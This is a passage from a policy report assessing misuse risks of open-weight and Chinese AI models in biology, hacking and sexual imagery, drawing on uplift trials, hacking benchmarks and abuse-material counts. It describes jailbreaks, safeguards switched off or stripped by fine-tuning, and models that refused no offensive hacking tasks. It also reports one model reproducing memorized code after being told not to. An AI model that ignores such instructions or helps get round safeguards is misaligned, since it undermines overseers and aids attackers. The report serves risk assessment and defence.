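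A month earlier, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had been less reassuring. It applied a framework, written by the laboratory and Concordia AI, that divides risks into green, yellow and red zones. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, where the framework calls for stronger protections and controlled deployment. None crossed the yellow line for hacking. The laboratory said a firmer conclusion on biology and chemistry would need detailed work on how an attack might proceed.

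Newer models have since made the comparison with o3 out of date. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, and *BioTIER* notes that GPT-5.5 has the same classification. Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

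Open-weight models have also become more capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released eight months after o3. Overall capability isn't the same as skill in biology, but the best open-weight models may no longer be below High, as gpt-oss was. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and Z.ai reported no safeguard results, so neither has supplied the kind of worst-case estimate that OpenAI made for gpt-oss.

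gpt-oss has become part of the baseline for judging other releases. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta found that its new model performed at or below the level of gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Coder and its own Llama 4 Maverick in chemistry and biology, and concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level this way without a large jump in any one of them.

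### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. The results so far depend heavily on whether the task is done on a computer or in a laboratory.

AI models greatly improve novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult problems from eight sets to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest problems. They estimated that participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets, using the internet but no AI, and the novices with models did better than them on three. The models often scored higher alone than when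 novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. Safeguards made little difference, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be put to harmful use.

The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar effect for written plans. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the odds that a non-expert would write a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with a leading model as with the internet alone (2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds, people using the model were less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.

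The clearest laboratory evidence comes from an eight-week trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without being taught the techniques. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with models achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

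The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and sized the trial accordingly. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the stage. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but it is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold improvement.

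UK AISI reports more success from internal studies in which novices completed hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed, but this could be because more diligent people asked more questions. In Active Site's trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

There is much less evidence about experts. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, although reviewers judged no plan fully workable. UK AISI found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on troubleshooting questions, but this doesn't measure how much an expert gains from using a model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that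 people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers.

None of these trials reports a separate result for people using a Chinese or open-weight model. Active Site blocked all models except those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The main models Zhang and colleagues name are also closed, and UK AISI doesn't identify the ones it used. Applying the results to Chinese models therefore requires a fairly modest inference. Active Site's participants used models without the companies' safety filters, much as someone running downloaded weights would, and the best open-weight models of 2026 are more capable overall than the closed models of mid-2025.

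### Materials, skill and tacit knowledge

Sceptics argue that lack of information was never the main obstacle to acquiring a biological weapon. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing the work and find hard to put into words. The Los Alamos study counts the skill needed to carry out complex procedures among the main barriers for novices. The history of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, offers some support for the sceptics' view. The sect had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

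Active Site's trial fits this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and practised the steps separately rather than as one project. Turner (2026) makes a related point in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* about how far biosecurity tests are from estimating real-world risk.

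A reanalysis of the same trial weakens the argument about skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished, which suggested that the practical work was the obstacle. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 41% of those people succeeded. Many of the others had followed a plan that could not have worked, and the models had often given incorrect advice. The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

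The 41% may overstate how much correct planning helps, because people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, and even among them, most failed. But if bad advice caused a good part of the failures, better models should help novices more than the 2025 result suggests. Models are also no longer limited to text. UK AISI found in mid-2025 that they had begun to outperform experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, a kind of help that written instructions leave out.

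People with laboratory training may be a greater concern than novices, because they already have much of the tacit knowledge that sceptics consider decisive. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can now do some biological design work on their own and let experts test far more designs than before. The known cases of concern also involve trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could find and block this activity because Claude is a closed model. Nobody monitors private copies of Kimi or GLM this way, so a lack of known cases with open-weight models is weak evidence that there are none.

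The sceptics' argument about materials has held up better than their argument about skill. No trial has tested whether a model helps people obtain the materials they would need, and advice alone doesn't supply them. The sceptics' best evidence on skill comes from models that are now more than a year old. Repeating Active Site's trial with current models, including an open-weight one, and with some participants who have laboratory experience would do more to settle the dispute than another set of written questions.

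### Explosives and other conventional weapons

Instructions for making explosives have circulated in print and online for decades, and making a crude device takes less skill than working with a virus, so a model probably adds less to what an attacker could already find. A single bombing also can't do nearly as much harm as a contagious disease. But many more people attempt attacks with explosives, and a model can save them time, answer follow-up questions and gather scattered information in one place. Results from the biology trials can't be used to estimate the uplift for explosives, because the tasks and obstacles are so different.

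Investigators have documented AI use in at least two American bombings. On 1 January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given information that was already public and had warned against harmful or illegal activity. In May 2025, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI said in a court filing that he had used an unnamed AI chat program to look up information on explosives.

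ChatGPT was a closed service, and the program in the Palm Springs case has not been publicly identified as Chinese or open-weight. Both attackers could also have used search engines, so neither case establishes that the attack depended on AI. But the cases do show that some attackers ask chatbots for this kind of help, and Chinese models have given it when jailbroken. Mindgard got the two Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations, according to Vallance, and FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked almost every time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro on subjects including terrorism.

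## Hacking assistance

An AI agent with access to a computer can look for a flaw, write an attack and carry it out, whereas someone who gets biology advice from a model still has to do the laboratory work. Testers can therefore measure how much of a hacking job a model does by itself. Deciding which hacking requests a model should refuse is much harder.

### Attackers and defenders ask for the same things

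People with different aims can give a model a program with a known flaw, ask in the same words for an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), and be satisfied by the same answer. The program's developer might want the exploit to find out how urgent a fix is. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, might want to convince a client that the danger is real. A criminal might want to attack everyone who hasn't installed the update yet.

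Refusing every request for an exploit would take a useful tool away from the people who fix software. By contrast, a developer loses little by refusing everyone who asks for complete instructions for a nerve agent, because few people have a legitimate need for them. A common compromise for exploits is to refuse requests that reveal bad intent, but a person can easily leave out their purpose or lie about it, and the model can't check.

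GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten exploit-development tasks. In each task, testers gave the model a vulnerable version of a browser component and the patch that fixes it, and asked for the most powerful exploit it could build. They allowed up to 300 messages per task, and GLM-5.2 never began to refuse. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks that aren't described as malicious.

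Those ten tasks resemble ordinary security research, so answering them wasn't necessarily a fault. But it means that GLM-5.2's good score on openly malicious requests is weak evidence of how much it would help a criminal who hid their intent. The problem is worse in long tasks, because much of what an intruder does inside a network, such as listing the machines on it, is also what an administrator does. A model working through an attack may therefore never reach a step that looks clearly wrong.

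A company running its own service can consider who is asking as well as what they ask. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments and held back the weights for two weeks. Once the weights were public, anyone could download the same model. Because refusals do so little to prevent hacking misuse, the danger from an open-weight model depends mostly on how well it can hack.

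### The British and American assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. They called it preliminary because how the model was hosted limited the tests they could run.

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each milestone on the way to a complete exploit, so it can score well above zero without finishing one. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

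The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 did not reach it in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models reached it in 20 on average. If the tasks were a random sample, no successes in 41 would put Kimi K3's true success rate below about 7%.

The American average comes from the newest models. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in April, scored 40.7% on the same benchmark and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%. Kimi K3 was therefore much closer to American models from a few months before. Differences of a few points between the two reports mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the earlier report, about three points lower than in the joint assessment.

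The second test simulated an attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. UK AISI, which built the test, divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and works alone, using up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5.

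Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. If each of Kimi K3's attempts had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker might not get ten attempts, because a failed one can alert the victim. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if directed to and given initial access.

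The model could take over a simulated network but produced no complete browser exploits. This is probably because browser engines are among the most carefully defended software, while the network's builders had put weaknesses in it. Many real organisations are also poorly defended, so the network test is probably the better guide to what an ordinary criminal could do with the model.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either kind of attack. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. The gap between 32% and 76% therefore measures ability, and it probably exaggerates the advantage a criminal would gain by choosing an American service, whose safeguards would block some of the work.

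The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at general tasks. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few good examples of hacking for another model to learn from. This explanation fits the scores, but so does the simpler one that Moonshot hadn't trained Kimi K3 much on exploit development. Z.ai's next model showed how quickly such training can raise hacking scores.

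### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports these results alongside two leading American models:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known flaws, 1,507 tasks | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Progress towards a full exploit, 41 tasks | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | Exploits completed, out of 869 tasks | 105 | 181 | 216 |
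| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Exploits completed, out of 869 tasks | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is too small to matter, because its score comes from a single run and chance could move it by a point or two. The version of Fable 5 in the table also passes some requests to a fallback model, which may lower Fable 5's results. On the two tests of building exploits, GLM-5.3 was well behind both American models but far ahead of its predecessor, which scored 24.4% on ExploitBench.

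Outside testers broadly confirm the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, and that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, non-identical assessment.

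Anthropic's comparison was the closest: in its tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but added that defenders can use it too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding also makes Anthropic's own restricted model look less exceptional, which is some reason to believe it.

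In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after the testers had told it not to. This is a reason for caution about scores on hacking tests, because a model that has memorized a published solution can pass a test without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. ExploitBench uses real flaws that engineers have already fixed, so some of a model's score on it could come from memory. Private tests, such as UK AISI's simulated networks, are less exposed to this problem.

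Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from post-training. In the model card, Z.ai describes the new hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios reports that the company also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 was not the limit of what its weights could do with more training, which matters to anyone judging a release by its test scores. The weights had been public since June, and two months later the developer had more than doubled the model's exploit score by training it further. Another well-funded group could in principle have started from the same weights. That would take a great deal of computing power and expertise, so it is a more realistic worry with governments than with ordinary criminals.

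### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates the lag by matching each open model to an earlier closed model that performed about as well. It puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, such as finding flaws or analysing a finished program. They range from tasks for a technically minded beginner to tasks for someone with over ten years' experience, although only eight are at the top level. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, at every level. On simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it used few networks and the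 results don't show whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has trouble keeping a long plan going.

Later estimates use different tests and don't agree exactly.

| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
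| UK AISI, July 2026, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AsiaOne, on the US government's September 2026 estimate | GLM-5.3 | — | About 4 months |
| Barry, for Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | — | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, December 2026, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 4 months |

The two or three months between the estimates for GLM-5.3 matter because UK AISI measured some of its largest-ever jumps in hacking ability when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026. A four-month lag would put GLM-5.3 at about the level of those models, while a lag of six to seven months would put it at the level of models from before the jump. Anthropic's 12% and 14% figures support the shorter estimate, at least for building exploits.

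In July, UK AISI could not say whether open models would repeat that jump, but by December one had. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot launched the model in October, about four months after Mythos 5, and published the weights in November, about five months after it.

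*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. There were too few attempts to show which model is better, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Neither model broke into the hardest network, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into. None of the networks had active human defenders.

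Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and UK AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42 in computing. Prices had already fallen sharply by the summer, when a full-length run on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get nearly as far, but its low price meant an attacker could try many targets and accept a high rate of failure.

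UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability become available without the same safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the closed models of late 2026 to have open-weight equivalents in 2027. A lag of four or five months is short, because many organisations take months to install a security update.

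### Misuse in real attacks

In the clearest public case, malware used an old and fairly small Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, to write commands for collecting information and documents from infected computers. The malware sent its requests to the model through Hugging Face's hosted service. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, reported in July 2025 that attackers had emailed the malware, which the team named LAMEHUG, to government bodies while posing as a ministry official. CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

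There is little doubt that APT28's malware used Qwen, because investigators had the malware and could see which model it contacted. Google's threat researchers also reported the malware that November, under another name, and called it the first they had seen query a language model in a live operation. The evidence that Qwen made the attack more dangerous is much weaker. The commands were routine, and a group as experienced as APT28 could have written them in advance. The attackers may have been testing the method.

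A case from early 2026 is better evidence that AI helps attackers, but weaker evidence about Chinese models. Amazon's security team reported in February that a Russian-speaking attacker had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skill and that AI let them work at a scale that would once have required a larger and more capable team. When a target was well defended, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one, much as the results on simulated networks would suggest.

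Amazon did not name the AI models. An independent security researcher who examined files on the attacker's exposed server identified them as DeepSeek, which helped plan attacks, and Anthropic's Claude. The identification of DeepSeek rests mainly on this one person's analysis, though the attacker's own files are good evidence. Nobody knows how much DeepSeek contributed to the result, or whether the attacker would have done as well with Claude alone.

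The evidence on fraud is weaker. In February 2025 the security company Check Point reported that criminals were discussing and sharing ways to use Qwen and DeepSeek to create password-stealing software, get around banks' anti-fraud checks and send spam in bulk. Forum posts like these show that criminals were interested within weeks of R1's release, but not that the tools worked or that anyone lost money, and people who sell criminal tools have reason to exaggerate. Fraud is also hard to trace to a model, because a well-written scam message rarely shows what wrote it.

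A malware sample is evidence that someone built a tool, but showing that criminals used it requires a victim or a record of an attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and news reports presented it as a new criminal threat. It turned out to be a prototype from researchers at New York University.

The Ukrainian and firewall attackers both used hosted services, so a host could in principle have noticed them and closed their accounts. Neither attacker is known to have run a private copy of a model, and attacks using one would be the hardest to document. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could estimate that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work because it had records of the group's activity. If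 an attacker ran a private copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the only such records would be on the attacker's own machines, and investigators would have to rely on mistakes like the exposed server in the firewall case.

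## Sexual content

Companies often list sexual content alongside weapons and hacking among the things their models should refuse. The label covers fiction and role-play about imaginary adults, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A safety score that combines these very different things can make a model that writes explicit romance look as dangerous as one that produces images of child sexual abuse.

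### Who is harmed, and what the law generally allows

Sexual fiction about imaginary adults depicts no real person, so any harm falls on the people who use it. A child may come across it, or a lonely adult may come to depend on a companion app. In most Western countries, adults can lawfully write and read such fiction, with some exceptions for obscenity. When a Western company's model declines to write a love scene, the refusal mostly reflects the company's taste and its worries about its brand and younger users. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) notes, however, that xAI deliberately allows its video generator to produce sexual content, which is unusual among the leading closed models. Chinese companies also have a legal reason to refuse. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted two developers of a companion app of producing obscene material for profit because users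 had sexual conversations with the app's characters.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) defines non-consensual intimate imagery as intimate imagery of a real, identifiable adult that someone produces or shares without that adult's consent. The definition excludes images of imaginary adults. Sharing non-consensual intimate imagery is a crime under American federal law and in England and Wales, where making it is also prohibited. A model's refusal to make such imagery protects a real person, so the refusal is justified even where the law has a gap.

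Child sexual abuse material depicts the sexual abuse of someone under 18, and consent is never a defence. England and Wales prohibit it even when the child is imaginary or the image is a cartoon. American law is narrower, because prosecutors generally have to show that an image of a wholly imaginary child is obscene. Safety and the law both require AI models to refuse to produce this material, regardless of a company's preferences.

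The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material online and works to remove it, says AI-made abuse material is not victimless. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes models that offenders have trained on photographs of known victims. One survivor, now in her twenties, was abused between the ages of three and eight, and offenders still use photographs of her from that time to make new images of her.

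IWF also argues that viewing abuse material can lead people to seek out children. It cites a 2021 survey in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing such material had made them think about seeking direct contact with a child. The respondents chose to take part, and the survey wasn't specifically about AI images, so it can't show how often AI-made material has this effect. IWF found no evidence for the opposite claim, that synthetic images keep offenders from harming children, and survivors are harmed whichever claim is right.

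### Why small models are enough

A sexual image of a real person is harmful in itself, whereas someone with instructions for a weapon still has to obtain materials and do the practical work. Accuracy also matters much less for an image than for a laboratory protocol, where a mistake can ruin the experiment. An image with a badly drawn hand can still humiliate the person in it.

Many image generators also run on an ordinary home computer, and those released in 2022 were already realistic enough to cause serious harm, so people who want to avoid a company's filters don't have to choose between expensive hardware and a weaker model. Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to fix software, but the delay does almost nothing to protect someone whose photographs are already online.

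A chatbot can decline a request in words, but most downloadable image and video generators just turn a description or photograph into an image or video, so their developers rely on a separate filter or on keeping sexual images out of the training data. Stability AI, a British company, included a filter with its first widely used image model in 2022, but people who downloaded the model could easily switch the filter off.

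Tampering therefore matters more than jailbreaking in this category. People often customise an image model by training a small add-on file, which alters some of the model's weights when loaded with it. An add-on might make the model imitate watercolour painting or reproduce a particular woman's face. Because the files are small, people can easily share them separately from the model.

These models are also hard to test. A tester can ask a chatbot for hacking help and throw away the answer, but making an image of child abuse is a crime, even for research. Mai and colleagues report that England and Wales created a legal defence for approved testers in 2026, but it is not yet in operation, and the United States has no equivalent. Researchers therefore can't measure compliance rates for abuse material as they do for malicious hacking requests. Most of the evidence comes from counting the models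 and images in circulation. Researchers can use these counts to roughly gauge the scale of the problem, but can learn little from them about how well a given model resists misuse.

### Models made to depict real people

The most detailed count of models is in *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which searched two popular model-sharing sites and found almost 35,000 versions of image models customised to depict an identifiable person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. In a closer analysis of about 2,000, 96% depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented.

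The count doesn't measure how many people made sexual images, since one person may download many models and a single model can produce any number of pictures. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images and relied on the models' names, labels and descriptions. Of the models on the main site, 14.5% were labelled "sexy", and well under 1% had an openly pornographic label. The labels probably understate the sexual use, because the site's rules against sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. But some of the 35,000 models may have had innocent uses, so it would be wrong to describe them all as pornography generators.

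Most of the people depicted by the hundred most downloaded models were actors or musicians, but the wider collection included a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Other research suggests that abuse has since shifted towards private individuals. Mai and colleagues cite a study of one online forum which found that 55.8% of targets weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The studies may not be directly comparable, but a shift is plausible because a few photographs from a social media account can now be enough to target someone.

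In May 2025, the site that hosted most of the models banned those depicting real people, and users moved thousands of copies to other sites. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched two sites for words that people often use to advertise models for non-consensual or abusive images, and found more than 29,000 results. This count is rougher than the one from Hawkins and colleagues, because a suggestive name doesn't prove what a model does.

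Many people make these images without downloading a model, through websites and apps that remove the clothes from a person in a photograph or put their face on another body. Some of these services run on modified open-weight models. According to Mai and colleagues, sites that produce fake nudes receive over 40 million unique visitors a month. They also cite a test in which 70% of 155 face-swapping services complied with requests for nude images.

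Closed models can cause the same harm when their safeguards are weak. In late December 2025, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to alter photographs of others without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of such images on X, points out that generative AI lowers the cost and technical skill needed to sexualise a real person. Grok lowered both further because users could just ask it to alter a picture. But xAI controlled the model, so it was able to restrict the feature in January 2026.

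### Chinese video models

Hawkins and colleagues focused on image models from Stability AI and the German company Black Forest Labs. Chinese developers became more important when the technology moved from still images to video.

Tencent released an open-weight video model in December 2024, and Alibaba followed with a more capable one in February 2025. 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* reports that hobbyists who make AI pornography adopted Alibaba's model within about 24 hours and shared dozens of videos. The speed suggests that Alibaba's safeguards did little to hinder them. A separate community that made sexual images of real people without their consent was also enthusiastic about the model, but the report doesn't establish how many of the early videos showed real people.

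Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure which models people were using. In autumn 2025 they counted search results for ten popular families of open-weight video models on discussion boards and on sites that distribute models and videos. They separated sexual results from the rest to see whether a model's share of the sexual material was larger than its share of everything else.

| Where they searched | Alibaba's share of sexual results | Alibaba's share of other results |
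|---|---|---|
| Discussion boards | 40% | 16% |
| Model-sharing sites | 62% | 41% |
| Videos on one site | 94% | 91% |

The discussion boards and model-sharing sites suggest that people chose Alibaba's models disproportionately for sexual material, but the videos suggest that these models had simply become the standard open-weight choice for all video. Stability AI's older video model accounted for 46% of the sexual results on discussion boards, a larger share than Alibaba's. Tencent's model accounted for 5% of sexual videos and 3% of other videos, but it was less common among sexual models than among other models. These counts cover all pornography, including videos of imaginary adults. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's popularity for pornography is a reasonable guide to its use for non-consensual images, which is plausible, but they could not check this directly.

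The developers had published very little about preventing this. Alibaba's technical report had one sentence on filtering sexual material out of the training data. None of the ten developers described any later training to suppress sexual output or make such a safeguard hard to undo. Kamachee and colleagues read only reports available in English, so they may have missed some Chinese documents. They also wrote to all ten developers, but only the makers of CogVideoX, a model from Z.ai and Tsinghua University, replied. They said they had filtered some sexual material from the training data and tested for sexual output. CogVideoX accounted for less than 1% of the sexual results on every measure, but it was not very popular for other purposes either, so the filtering may not be the reason.

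Some products have weak safeguards even without modification. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found that several video generators, mostly from Chinese companies, lacked basic protections against making nude or pornographic videos of people without their consent. People in China are affected too. Caixin Global's *China Grapples With Its Own Epidemic of Deepfake Porn and Fraud* (2026) reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, removed over 380,000 videos in 2025 for breaking its pornography rules, but that figure doesn't separate AI-made videos from others.

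### Counts of AI-made abuse material

IWF publishes the most regular counts of AI-made child sexual abuse material. Its analysts look at each item and decide whether it is illegal under British law. The table combines figures from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* with the latest half-year count, as reported by Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The 2024 figure for still images is IWF's two-year total minus the other figures. A dash means these sources give no figure.

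| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | — |

News reports in October 2026 emphasised that analysts had found 40% more images in six months than in the whole of 2025. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes that this comparison covers only still images. The baseline is low because the number of still images had fallen by about a third in 2025. Even so, analysts found images in early 2026 at nearly three times the average rate for 2025 and almost twice the rate for 2024.

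IWF counted more than 260 times as many AI-made child sexual abuse videos in 2025 as in 2024, but its combined total for AI-made images and videos rose just 14%. Its analysts believe that people who make this material moved from images to video as the tools improved, which would explain why the number of videos rose while the number of images fell. In 2025, analysts put 65% of the AI-made videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-made images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

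These figures are a poor guide to how much material exists. IWF says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and that it cannot see material people keep on their own devices or exchange privately. AI-made material is still a small part of all the abuse material it handles. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that the harm from AI-made intimate imagery in general is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

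The IWF calls open models the tool of choice for offenders because people can run and retrain them privately, without moderation. Its analysts have also seen offenders warn each other against commercial online services, where their activity might identify them. This suggests that accounts and logs deter some offenders even when a filter might fail. The evidence comes from offenders' discussions rather than from identifying the model behind each image, so it may underrepresent people who use a simple app and never discuss their methods. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material, but they cite an earlier IWF report among their sources, so their account is not fully independent.

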